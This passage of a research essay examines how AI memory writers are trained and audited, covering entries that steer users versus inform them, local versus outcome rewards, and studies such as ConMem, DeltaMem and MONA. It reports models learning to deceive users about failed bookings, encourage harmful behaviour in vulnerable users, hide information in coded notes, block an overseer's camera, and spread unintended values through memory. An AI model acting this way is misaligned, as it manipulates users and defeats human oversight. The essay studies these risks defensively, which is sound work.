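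Tests are more informative when they compare writers at several fixed store sizes rather than at whatever size each writer chooses. A writer that mostly copies should do well with a large store and fall behind as the size limit gets smaller.

### Comparing entries with the conversation

An audit against the original conversation can catch what an answer score misses. It must check both whether the conversation supports each entry and whether each important fact in the conversation has an entry. The first check would catch the invented claim about the park, and the second would catch the loss of Scout's name.

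Checking only whether saved entries are accurate would favour a writer that saves almost nothing. On HaluMem, a benchmark that tests the separate steps of memory systems, Yang and colleagues found that a system called AtomMem had the highest accuracy for extracted memories, 87.5 percent, but had recorded only 0.28 percent of what it should have. TRUSTMEM was less accurate, at 67.81 percent, but had recorded 56.73 percent. These results don't suggest that AtomMem was gaming the measure, but a writer trained on accuracy alone could learn to save just as little.

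A model can do most of the reading. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge updates from 463 texts. It found important omissions in 8.08 percent of TRUSTMEM's updates, damage to correct information in 0.14 percent and invented content in 0.01 percent. These rates depend on the judge's reliability, and Liu and colleagues warn that a checking model can approve a writer's mistakes. The risk is greater if the writer was trained against the same judge.

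People should therefore read some entries themselves. If 1 percent of entries contain something invented, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. It also makes sense to read the entries that the search program returns most often, because harmful padding would show up there and those entries can influence the most answers.

A verbatim copy of the conversation passes an audit in both directions, so an audit can't replace a size limit. An entry that is true but harmful, such as an accurate note that Andrew dislikes being corrected, can also pass.

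## Telling entries that inform from entries that steer

A note such as "Andrew dislikes being corrected" can be accurate and still do harm, so we have to distinguish entries by how they produce their effects. An *informing entry* affects later sessions by accurately reporting something, while a *steering entry* does so by directing behaviour, whether or not it reports anything true.

Both change what the reader does, since an entry that changed nothing would be useless. They differ in whether the effect depends on the entry being true. Suppose we could test an entry on two users who are alike except that the entry is true of only one of them. For each user, we measure how much the entry raises the outcome reward:

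Δ = reward with the entry − reward without it.

Suppose the entry "the user is allergic to nuts" raises the share of acceptable meal suggestions by 0.30 for a user who has the allergy and lowers it by 0.10 for a user who doesn't, because the reader leaves out good meals unnecessarily. This entry informs, because it helps only when it is true. Now suppose "this user dislikes being corrected" raises the share of good ratings by 0.20 for a user who does dislike it and by 0.15 for one who doesn't, because agreement tends to please people either way. Only 0.05 of the 0.20 gain depends on the entry being true, so the entry mostly steers.

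### Four hard cases

The nut allergy entry is easy to classify as one that informs. It works almost like a command, since the reader will leave nuts out of every recipe, but it does so by stating a fact, which someone can correct if it is wrong.

The entry "Always run the tests first" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. The writer could instead have saved "On 3 March, the user asked for the tests to be run before any other work", and the reader would do the same thing. That version can be false, and if it is, running the tests first may waste the user's time. A rule against imperative sentences would remove many useful entries, since standing instructions are a large part of what people want from memory. The rule would also be easy to get around, because "good assistants don't point out this user's mistakes" is grammatically a statement.

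A memory entry such as "The user prefers short answers" may become true because the writer saved it. Suppose the writer guesses this from one hurried message. The reader then gives short answers for a month, and the user gets used to them and stops asking for detail. An auditor who compares the entry with the user's recent behaviour will find that it fits, so the auditor should instead check whether the conversation supported the entry when the writer saved it. A developer can also have the reader occasionally give a longer answer and see how the user responds.

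The last case is a note that steers later sessions toward an aim nobody requested, such as "encourage the user to move more of their work to this assistant". If the note is reworded as "the user would benefit from moving more of their work to this assistant", it looks like a finding about the user, and an auditor would have to ask what evidence supports it.

### Criteria for an acceptable entry

Three criteria seem useful for deciding which entries to worry about, since an instruction can be legitimate and a statement can manipulate: whether someone with the authority to request the instruction did so, whether the entry would help even if it were false, and whether its benefit comes from changing what the user later requests.

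| Entry | Authorised? | Helps if false? | Works by changing the user's requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is allergic to nuts" | No direction to authorise | No | No |
| "Always run the tests first" | Yes, if the user asked | Makes no claim | No |
| "The user prefers short answers", from a guess | No | Possibly, once the user adapts | Partly |
| "Remind Andrew every Friday to bring his tax forms" | Yes, he asked | Makes no claim | Yes |
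| "Encourage Andrew to bring short, simple requests" | No | Makes no claim | Yes |
| "This user is easily persuaded" | No | No | Yes, if the reader exploits it |

No single criterion is enough to separate entries that inform from entries that steer. The Friday reminder changes what Andrew asks for, but he wanted it to. The note about being easily persuaded is harder to classify. A reader that seeks good ratings can benefit from the note only if it is true, so the truth test classes it as informing. The danger lies in how such a reader uses an accurate fact, and a developer who checks only for steering entries would miss it.

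A user's authority covers how long the answers they receive should be, but not what an assistant should recommend to other people who share the same memory store. Authority can also come from a task, without anyone approving each instruction. If a user asks a coding agent to keep a project working and the agent notes that one test must run before another, the note serves the user's aim.

### Harmless guidance in MemoPilot

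The guidance that MemoPilot writes for its game player is steering of this kind. The developers chose the aim of winning chips, and "Do not fold to opponent's raises" serves that aim, although nobody approved that particular instruction.

Cai and colleagues' format also lets someone check the reasons behind the guidance. The notes label each claim about the opponent as "hypothesis", "verified" or "confirmed". These labels aren't always reliable. In the paper's poker example, the label on the claim that the opponent raises too much changes from "verified" to "confirmed" between one update and the next, although the listed evidence is still the same single hand.

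They also tested how much of the effect came from the wording. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was told to rewrite the notes in more natural English and keep all the strategy and numbers. The average score fell from 3.28 to 3.12 in rock-paper-scissors and from 2.07 to 1.65 in poker. Most of the effect therefore came from content that a person could read and assess. The 20% drop in poker may mean that the original phrasing suited the player, or that the rewriting changed something that mattered.

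MemoPilot's guidance is harmless partly because the opponent is another language model in a game. If the opponent were a human user and the reward were good ratings instead of chips, the same training would favour notes on how to exploit that user's habits.

### Equal rewards for better answers and easier requests

An entry can raise an outcome reward either by improving the answers or by changing what the user asks for. Suppose half of Andrew's requests are hard and half are easy, and the assistant succeeds at 40 percent of the hard ones and 90 percent of the easy ones, so its overall success rate is 65 percent.

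- An informing entry about his paperwork raises success on hard requests to 70 percent and leaves his requests as they were. Overall success is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80.
- A steering entry leads him to bring fewer hard requests, so they fall to 20 percent of the total. The assistant is no better at either sort of request. Overall success is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80.

Both entries raise the reward by 0.15, so GRPO would reinforce both writes equally.

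We can separate the two sources of the gain. Let p₀(q) and p₁(q) be the shares of requests of type q without and with the entry, and let s₀(q) and s₁(q) be the corresponding success rates. The total change in reward is

Σ p₀(q) × [s₁(q) − s₀(q)] + Σ [p₁(q) − p₀(q)] × s₁(q).

The first sum is the improvement on the requests Andrew would have made anyway, and the second is the gain from changing his requests. For the informing entry, the first sum is 0.15 and the second is 0. For the steering entry, the first is 0 and the second is −0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.15.

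The second sum is always zero with recorded dialogues, but it can be positive with live users or simulated users who react. Training can then reward the writer for changing users.

Developers also can't detect steering from a fixed log. If a writer learned to steer through some other training, its steering entries would still have no effect on questions that were already recorded. Developers have to compare the later requests of users who have such entries with those of similar users who don't.

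The developer could also score each store on the requests users make when the entry is absent, which removes the second sum from the reward. But some of the changes an entry causes in requests are good. Andrew may stop asking which forms he has filed because the assistant now keeps track of them, and a reward based only on his old requests would give the writer no credit for sparing him the question.

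### Experiments on influencing preferences

Researchers studied this incentive in recommender systems before memory for language models became common. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. One recommender learned to maximise engagement at each step, and another over the whole interaction.

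The engagement measure used each user's tastes at that moment, so it did not penalize the system for changing them. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the items users chose against the users' initial tastes, and against the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random. They then trained a long-term recommender to do well on these two scores as well as on engagement.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
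|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would not have valued when they started. The short-term recommender shifted tastes in the same direction but less strongly, so shortening the reward span reduced the influence without removing it. Adding the extra scores lowered engagement by about 30 percent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. They also designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would be rewarded, so the results show what can happen under this incentive, not how often it happens on real platforms.

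A developer could apply the same idea to memory by judging later sessions partly by what Andrew wanted before the writer saved an entry. He had wanted help with hard forms, so a session full of easy requests would score badly. But this would also penalise entries that helped him learn something and change his mind for good reasons.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models also learn manipulation from feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained, on simulated approval and disapproval from users. The model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or violence.

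Williams and colleagues then limited this exploitable feedback to 2 percent of the users in the therapy-like conversations. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A memory store could provide such cues, so an accurate note about a vulnerable user can be dangerous if the model that reads it was trained on ratings.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model didn't need a long reward span to learn manipulation. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was unstable and they thought their method didn't work well enough at longer spans. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether longer spans make manipulation worse.

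The safeguards they tried worked only partly. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. All the users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues in which real people judged a model's answers. Training made that model better at convincing them that wrong answers were right.

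None of these experiments trained a memory writer, but Williams and colleagues suggested that a memory function might let users teach a model, on purpose or by accident, harmful behaviour that appears only with their own profile. Researchers have since begun to test how stored entries affect answers. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two benchmarks, OP-Bench and MemSyco-Bench, in which memory made assistants personalise answers too much or flatter users.

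### Answers with and without an entry

Leave-one-out values measure how much an entry changes a score. To detect steering, we also need to check whether the entry changes answers it should not affect. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this before deciding whether to store an entry. A language model writes three questions: one where the entry should help, one where it should be irrelevant, and one where something has changed so that applying the entry would be a mistake. The model answers each question once with the entry and once without it.

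One judge compares the two answers without knowing which had the entry, and a separate auditor decides whether the entry caused the difference. The program then gives 1 point for a useful effect on the relevant question, −0.5 for needless use on the irrelevant one, and −1.5 for a harmful effect on the risky one. It averages the points across the questions. The entry is stored if the average is positive and rejected if it is negative, and another judge decides if it is zero.

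Suppose Andrew asked for brief work messages and the writer saved "Andrew wants brief messages". The entry helps with an email to a colleague (+1), has no effect on a question about taxes (0), and makes a letter to a grieving friend too curt (−1.5). The average is about −0.17, so the program rejects the entry. If the auditor misses the harm and scores the letter 0, the average rises to about +0.33 and the program stores the entry. It would be better to add "at work" to the entry, but the method can only accept or reject it.

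Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,079 candidate memories that chatbot users had marked as worth storing or not, with synthetic dialogues to supply the missing context. Its decisions matched the users' labels in 75.16 percent of cases, only slightly more than the 72.2 percent that storing everything would have matched. The method kept 88.96 percent of the entries that users wanted but rejected only 39.33 percent of those they didn't. Among entries that applied a fact in the wrong context, as in Andrew's letter, it rejected 12.90 percent, or 4 of 31.

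MemoryBank, an older method that scores entries by recency, relevance and importance, rejected 69.67 percent of the unwanted entries but kept only 66.24 percent of the wanted ones. So comparing answers did not make the program better at catching bad entries. Agreement with users rose to 77.85 percent when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Qwen3.8-Max as the underlying model.

The auditor was essential. Without it, agreement fell to 55.05 percent, probably because two answers to the same question often differ for reasons unrelated to the entry.

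Cao and colleagues measure misplaced influence in finer detail. They break stored memories into single propositions and label how much each should affect the answer to a given question: not at all, in a limited way, or enough to determine a main conclusion. A judge model then uses written criteria for each proposition to assess how much it influenced the answer, without comparing that answer to one produced without the proposition. A human annotator agreed with 96.7 percent of the judge's decisions in a sample of 150.

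| Model | Too much influence | Too little influence | Every proposition right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.33% | 35.82% | 28.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.40% | 37.93% | 19.09% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.16% | 31.11% | 12.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.24% | 61.60% | 15.29% |

The first two columns give the share of responses with at least one such error, and a response can have both. Even the best model gave some memory too much influence in over half of its responses. This matters for steering because an unwanted aim in the store could affect sessions where it is irrelevant. But most of these errors are probably ordinary mistakes about relevance, such as letting an old preference override the current request. The benchmark doesn't test for manipulation.

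The comparison with and without memory comes in Cao and colleagues' training method. It keeps the response fixed, removes some propositions from the input, and calculates how the probability of each token changes:

d = log p(token with the propositions) − log p(token without them).

If "nut-free" has a probability of 0.6 with the allergy entry and 0.15 without it, d is log 4, or about 1.39, so the entry strongly supports that word. A word that is equally likely either way has d = 0. Both calculations use the same response, so chance differences between two answers can't affect d. Training then assigns more of the reward or penalty to the tokens that depended on the propositions.

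This raised the share of Qwen3-8B's responses in which every proposition had the right influence from 15.29 to 67.89 percent, compared with 52.18 percent for ordinary GRPO. Still, 23.49 percent of responses showed too much influence. An auditor could use the same calculation to find which parts of an answer depend on a suspicious entry. But ConMem and MemCalib evaluate one answer at a time, so neither would measure the gain from an entry that makes Andrew's requests easier over several weeks.

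### Could notes spread unintended values?

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs can change how a model applies its goals even when the goals stay the same. For example, a model trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people and save that conclusion to memory. In later sessions, it would apply the same goal to those systems too. The saved entry is a statement rather than an instruction, and Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate beliefs like this from the useful things a model learns on the job.

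*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a rare tendency might then become common. Suppose a model occasionally forms a long-term aim that its developers didn't intend. If the model wants to influence later sessions, it has a reason to write about its aims in memory, which it wouldn't have if it had no interest in the future. Among the values that occasionally appear, those about influencing the future are therefore especially likely to end up in memory.

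Whether a note spreads by copying depends on how many sessions read it and how often those sessions write a similar one. As an illustration, if 20 sessions read each note and one in ten writes a similar one, each note leads to two more on average and the number grows. If only one in 40 does, each note leads to half a note on average and the copying eventually stops. An entry could also influence many sessions without being copied if the search program keeps returning it.

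Outcome rewards wouldn't necessarily stop an AI system from writing notes about unrequested aims. If such a note has no effect on later scores, training neither rewards nor penalizes it, apart from any penalty for taking up space.

Researchers have observed stored entries influencing AI systems where they shouldn't, and systems manipulating simulated users. But a memory writer that learns from live users' ratings to write manipulative entries is still hypothetical, and so is a value that spreads between sessions through notes. Redwood Research calls the spread of values "currently speculative" and knows of no clear example. Herd mentions reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, perhaps helped by their memory, but treats them as anecdotes. He says researchers could test the idea now by letting a model with a memory store form beliefs in a simulated text world.

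The main reply to the concern is that people can read a text store. They can search it for unsourced instructions, delete entries or restore an earlier version of the whole store, all of which are harder with a model's weights. This is a strong argument for keeping memory in plain text. Redwood Research agrees that text is easier to audit, but warns that developers may come to prefer formats that people can't read if those work better, and that a model could hide a message in ordinary wording.

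A developer can check for hidden messages by having another model paraphrase the entries, as Cai and colleagues did with MemoPilot's notes. If an entry loses most of its effect when it is reworded without changing its meaning, its effect depended on something other than its apparent content. Paraphrasing won't catch an entry like "this user dislikes being corrected", which anyone can read and which works just as well in other words. To catch entries like that, the developer has to examine how they affect later sessions.

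Redwood Research also suggests tracking how often the model refers to each entry, and running a copy of the model without the memory store to monitor the one that uses it. The copy can't pick up an unwanted aim from the entries, but it may not recognise a harmful action whose purpose is clear only to someone who has read them.

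## Replacing later usefulness with immediate scores

An entry that makes Andrew's requests easier over several weeks earns reward for doing so only if training counts what happens in those weeks. A developer can remove that reward by scoring each write immediately and ignoring what happens afterwards. The developer then needs a score that favours entries people will need later, without evidence of what they did need.

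A score that arrives immediately may still contain such evidence. A strict test of locality asks two questions about it:

1. Would the score have been different if anything after the write had gone differently?
2. Did anyone train the model that computes the score on later answers or task results?

The score is local only if both answers are no. A local score can still use a question fixed before training, because no write can change that question. Such a score favours the facts needed to answer the question, but it doesn't reward the writer for changing what happens later.

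### Learning to store by predicting

Researchers tried to train memory without relying on distant reward before language models kept notes. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes MERLIN, an agent that acts in simulated 3D environments. One part of MERLIN compresses and stores what the agent perceives at each moment, and another part reads these records and chooses actions. The storing part learns by predicting and reconstructing what the agent perceives, and it doesn't receive the learning signal for actions.

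The agent could therefore learn to record a landmark before it had ever earned a reward by returning there. On tasks that needed memory, MERLIN did better than agents that had a similar store but learned from reward alone. But the part of MERLIN that stores memories also learned to predict future reward, so MERLIN doesn't fully pass the strict test.

### Compression, faithfulness and reconstruction

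The simplest local scores don't require knowing what matters, but each has an obvious failure when used alone. For example, TRUSTMEM and Mem-α share a compression term, 1 − (length of the store ÷ length of the input). It reaches its maximum of 1 when the store is empty, so on its own it would teach the writer to save nothing. Both systems give this term a small weight and rely on the reward for correct answers to encourage saving.

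Faithfulness is the share of saved claims that the source supports. AtomMem's results on HaluMem showed that a system can score well on it while saving very little. For an empty store, this share is 0 ÷ 0. If the program treats that as perfect, the empty store gets a perfect score for both compression and faithfulness, so adding the two scores still rewards saving nothing.

Reconstruction fails in the opposite direction. It measures how well a model could recover the input x from the entry m, for example by

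log p(x given m).

Suppose a session has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them are about Andrew's dogs. An entry about the dogs might save two bits on each of those 20 tokens, or 40 bits in total. An equally long entry about the small talk might save only one bit on each of 300 tokens, or 300 bits in total. Reconstruction would therefore score the small-talk entry higher. A penalty on length would make the store smaller, but the small-talk entry would still rank above the one about the dogs.

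A useful local score therefore requires a way to tell which content matters. This can come from a list of correct entries, the answer to a known question, or a judge.

### Matching a store written in advance

In *DeltaMem* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates a fictional user and a series of events in that user's life. For each event, it first writes the changes that should be made to memory, with keywords for each change, and then writes a dialogue to go with them. Training can therefore compare the memory writer's store after each session with a target store.

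The comparison ignores entries that are identical in both stores. It pairs the remaining entries by similarity of meaning and drops pairs whose similarity is below 0.75. Each surviving pair scores the share of the target's keywords that appear in the writer's entry. With T for the total of these scores, the main part of the reward is the F1 of

precision = T ÷ (differing entries in the writer's store) and recall = T ÷ (differing entries in the target).

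Suppose the target contains "Andrew has two dogs, Buddy and Scout", with the keywords "two", "Buddy" and "Scout", and "Andrew buys pet food on Fridays", with the keywords "pet food" and "Fridays". The writer's entry about the dogs has all three keywords and scores 1. Its second entry, "Andrew buys pet food every week", has one of the two keywords and scores 0.5. A third entry, about the weather, matches nothing. T is then 1.5, precision is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, recall is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.6.

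F1 makes up 80 percent of the reward. The rest depends on correct format and on whether the writer found the existing entries it needed to change. To prevent reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues give no credit for new text that overwrites an entry the target leaves unchanged, even if the text matches a target.

The reward passes the strict test, although the targets may reflect some knowledge of the future. When several invented events are related, the generator bases a lasting entry on the earliest one, and later events revise that entry. But the writer can't change those events, so the reward doesn't encourage it to influence them.

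Zhang and colleagues tested the writer on benchmarks whose questions played no part in the reward. These are the results for their 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, answers | 71.04 | 75.13 |
| PersonaMem, answers | 57.10 | 63.61 |
| HaluMem, answers | 62.50 | 66.43 |
| HaluMem, extracting memories | 68.02 | 80.65 |
| HaluMem, updating memories | 31.77 | 41.54 |

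This is good evidence that a local score can improve later answers, though answers improve less than notes. On HaluMem, extraction scores rose by 12.6 points and answer scores by only 3.9, so much of what the writer learned to save probably made no difference to the answers.

The results also depend on how the matching is done. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 reduced the trained writer's F1 on LoCoMo from 50.72 to 47.93, barely above the 47.27 it had before training. Replacing keyword coverage with plain similarity lowered the score on PersonaMem by about three points.

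Zhang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are too sparse, because the reader makes mistakes and the questions don't cover every entry. Their system beats Memory-R1 on LoCoMo by 75.13 to 62.34, but it was already 8.7 points ahead before training, so most of the lead comes from differences other than the reward. Five of Memory-R1's figures in that comparison are also identical to those for another system, LightMem, which suggests a copying error.

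### Moving closer to a known answer

A developer with questions and answers can use them to score individual writes without waiting for a reader. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, do this in ReMemR1, a system that reads a long text in chunks and rewrites a running note after each. It can also search its own earlier notes, which helps when a detail turns out to matter only later. After each rewrite, the writer earns

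(share of the answer's words in the new note) − (share in the previous note).

If the answer is "Scout", a rewrite that adds the name to the note earns 1, and a later rewrite that drops it earns −1. The penalty goes to the step that lost the name, whereas a single reward for the final answer would spread the penalty over all the steps. A search earns a similar bonus if it retrieves answer words missing from both the current note and the current chunk.

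The score gives no credit for facts that lead to the answer but don't contain its words. To find out where Scout's breeder lives, the writer may first need the breeder's name, but the score doesn't reward saving it. The score also gives full marks to a note saying "Scout is not Andrew's dog". The printed formula for the gain puts the two texts in the wrong order. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, it would measure how much of the note consists of answer words, so the code is also worth checking when reproducing the method.

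The gain in answer words is a local score by the strict test, but it only works for questions the developer knows. ReMemR1's writer is also given the question, so the method doesn't train it to choose among facts that might be needed later. The full reward also includes a non-local part, which is whether the final answer is correct.

### A verifier for every change

TRUSTMEM computes its local score without a target or an answer. A frozen language model, the verifier, reads the new chunk, the writer's edits and the entries they touch. It checks whether the important information in the chunk is now in memory, whether valid older entries are intact, and whether the source supports the new text, then outputs a score from 0 to 1. The first check prevents an empty memory from scoring highest, but it depends on what the verifier classifies as important.

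Yang and colleagues add this score to the reward with a weight of 0.1, alongside the score for later answers, which has a weight of 1. They also use it to compare eight attempts at each chunk. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.15, an extra training term makes the higher-scoring set of edits more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. This term needs only a reliable order, so it still works if the verifier is consistently too generous.

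The full system averaged 66.3 on validation data. It averaged 58.7 without the verifier's reward, and 60.3 when the verifier's score was used only as a reward, with no ranking. If the version that scored 58.7 also had no ranking, then ranking accounts for 6.0 points of the 7.6-point drop from the full system. Most of the loss without the verifier was on classification tasks, where the average fell from 70.1 to 58.3.

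Yang and colleagues say the attempts they rank start from the same store. Eight separate passes through a stream would have different stores after the first chunk, as in Memory-R2, unless the program resets them. Without a reset, the ranking may penalize a writer at chunk 9 for a mistake it made at chunk 2.

The verifier's score passes the strict test because the verifier's training didn't use later answers, but the full reward fails because it also depends on those answers. Yang and colleagues never train a writer without them, so their results show that a verifier can improve an outcome reward but don't show that it can replace one.

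### A judge that sees the whole attempt

In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave answer correctness out of the reward. Their system first stores the whole history as a bank of events. When a question comes, the model searches the bank, and after each search it can add a note to its working memory, skip the results or stop. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters scores every step.

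The reward model learns in two stages. It first learns to reproduce scores from fixed rules, which check whether a step found or saved evidence that annotators had marked as necessary. It then learns to prefer the scores of a stronger model that reasons about each step. In both stages, its input includes the correct answer, the marked evidence and the complete attempt.

Its scores would allow separate credit for each step, but the training method combines them into one number by averaging the scores within each type of action and then averaging across the types. Suppose two searches score 0.8 and 0.4, one added note scores 0.9, and the decision to stop scores 0.6. The searches average 0.6, so the whole attempt scores (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.7, and every step gets credit based on that 0.7. A note therefore gets credit for a good search that comes after it, so the reward fails the strict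 test even though its span ends with the current question.

Training raised F1 on LoCoMo from 55.8 to 61.0. Without the reward model's second stage, F1 was 58.8, so simple rules about marked evidence accounted for more than half of the gain. The closest competitor, Mem-T, scored 58.7 using rewards derived from final answers. But Mem-T stores and searches its memory differently, so the 2.3-point gap doesn't show which reward is better.

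### Judges that learn from later success

Long tasks are expensive to run, so a developer may want a model that predicts their results. In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind, MemRM, for coding agents that shorten their own history as they work. One attempt at a software repair cost about $2.10 in model calls and took around ten minutes. MemRM takes the agent's input before and after the shortening and predicts in under a second whether the agent will behave the same.

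MemRM's training set contains 18,642 examples labelled safe or harmful. The labels draw on whether the agent completed the whole task, whether changing the history altered its next action in a replay, and a language model's assessment of the omitted text. Because task completion is a later result, MemRM fails the strict test, even though its input includes only what is available when the agent shortens its history.

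On new examples of the kind it was trained on, MemRM scored a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen harmful one 98.5 percent of the time. It did little better than chance overall when the history was shortened in other ways or the task was web browsing instead of coding. On the 20 to 27 percent of these cases that a selection rule kept, it scored the safe case higher 71 to 75 percent of the time.

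This is a serious weakness in a training reward, because training changes how the writer shortens its history, making the results less like the examples MemRM was trained on. Xu and colleagues propose using MemRM for training, but their main experiments test it only as a classifier.

*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns written criteria instead of a numeric score. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes down what distinguishes them under the headings completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. Some criteria apply to all users and others only to one. For example, the rubric for a user whose preferences often change treats preferences more than two conversations old as out of date.

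Later answers still decide whether training encourages or discourages an attempt. In successful attempts, the rubric gives extra credit to some of the writer's words. A frozen copy of the model reads the rubric, and if this makes a word more probable than the writer found it, the credit for that word becomes

A × [1 + λ × m × (w − 1)].

Here A is the ordinary advantage, w is at most 1.28, and λ is 0.5. The value of m lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for words that were surprising to the writer, which are more likely to be new decisions than text copied from the old note. The rubric can therefore add at most 0.5 × 0.28, or 14 percent.

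The method reached 76.76 percent accuracy on PersonaMem's shorter histories, compared with 67.47 for the best alternative, and removing the rubric's weighting lowered it to 62.16. That drop is surprisingly large for an adjustment of at most 14 percent, even if it accumulates over eight rounds of training, so the result needs repeating. When Han and colleagues also applied the rubric to failed attempts, accuracy fell to 57.23, lower than without any weighting. They think a rubric is more reliable for identifying which edits helped than which edit caused a failure.

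### Which scores pass the test

| Score | What determines it | Local? |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaMem, match with the target | Entries and keywords fixed before training | Yes |
| TRUSTMEM, verifier alone | The new text, the edits and the entries they touch | Yes |
| TRUSTMEM, full reward | The same, plus later answers | No |
| ReMemR1, gain in answer words | Two successive notes and a fixed answer | Yes |
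| ReMemR1, full reward | The same, plus the final answer | No |
| All-in-One Memory | Every step in the attempt, including later ones | No |
| MemRM | A model trained partly on task results | No |
| Personalized Memory Rubrics | Later answers, and criteria learned from them | No |

The second question of the test matters because a model trained on later success is itself a value estimate. A judge trained on three-session totals would learn to score the faithful entry about Andrew's forms 0.30 and the steering entry about simple requests 0.40. The writer would therefore still learn to steer, even though the judge would score each entry immediately.

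A judge that wasn't trained on results from later sessions can also use its general knowledge to predict which notes will be useful. It can approve a note about a tax deadline eleven months away, which a reward based on only three sessions would miss. But it can't reward a benefit it fails to predict. If Andrew mentions a reference number that looks trivial but turns out to be essential, the writer gets no credit for saving it.

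Retraining the judge can undo this separation. If a developer retrains it every month on which entries proved useful, the writer's reward again depends on later results, with a month's delay.

### MONA's trade

Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of unforeseen benefits on purpose. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces the later rewards in the usual return with the overseer's approval, so the credit for an action at step t is

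rₜ + approval of the action at step t.

If an overseer scores the entry about Andrew's forms 0.8 and the entry about simple requests 0.1, the writer never receives the 0.30 that the second entry would earn in the third session.

Besides the experiment with easy test cases, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two other settings, and in both it prevented a strategy that the AI learned under ordinary training. In one, a language model handled loan applications in two steps and wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, it learned to pass that information to the second step in coded form. In the other, a simple agent on a grid was meant to push a single box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera that would have ended the task, so that it could push in more boxes.

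The loan experiment is the closest to memory writing, because its first step leaves text for the second. It suggests that removing credit for later results can remove the incentive to hide messages in notes, where an overseer reading them might not notice the messages. However, all three settings are small, and none has a memory store that lasts over many sessions.

Approval can reward ideas the overseer would not have had. If the writer finds an unusual way to organise its notes and the overseer sees its value on reading it, the writer gets the reward. The writer loses only strategies whose value becomes clear through their results. But nothing now corrects the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer likes confident, detailed entries, it will get more of them whether or not they help anyone.

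### What a local score can't know

The difficulty is greatest when storage space is short. Suppose a session contains 20 facts of equal length and the store has room for ten. Users will later ask about ten of the facts with a probability of 0.3 each, and about the other ten with a probability of 0.02 each.

| Facts kept | Coverage | Faithfulness | Expected questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten likely ones | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
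| Five of each | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| The ten unlikely ones | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

These stores get the same coverage and faithfulness scores, although the best is 15 times as useful as the worst. A score can rank the first store higher only if it gives some facts more weight than others, and those weights are a guess about which facts will be useful later. DeltaMem's targets, TRUSTMEM's criterion for important information and MONA's approval all include such a guess. With an outcome reward, the system would learn the difference from the questions themselves.

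A developer could also take the weights from records of what people asked before the writer was in use. These weights would reflect real needs without rewarding the writer for changing them, because the writer had no influence on those questions. They would become outdated if needs changed, and they wouldn't reflect the needs of a particular user such as Andrew, who may ask about his forms every week even if most people never do.

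With plenty of space, the guess matters less, because the writer can keep all 20 facts and leave the selection to the search program.

### Comparing local and outcome rewards directly

A fair comparison would train the same writer on the same data, once using only a local score and once using only later answers. None of the main experiments described here does this. DeltaMem is never trained on answers, and every trained version of TRUSTMEM learns at least partly from them.

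Shi and colleagues come closest, because they varied the balance between the final answer and the step-by-step scores in ReMemR1 and kept everything else the same. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and padded each question's evidence with irrelevant documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each weight on the final answer, for the six lengths with complete results. The last row gives the simple mean across these six lengths.

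| Documents | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| 200 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| 400 | 59.6 | 74.0 | 66.1 | 62.5 |
| 1,600 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| 3,200 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 |
| 6,400 | 63.3 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 52.0 |
| Average | 63.6 | 67.5 | 63.9 | 55.8 |

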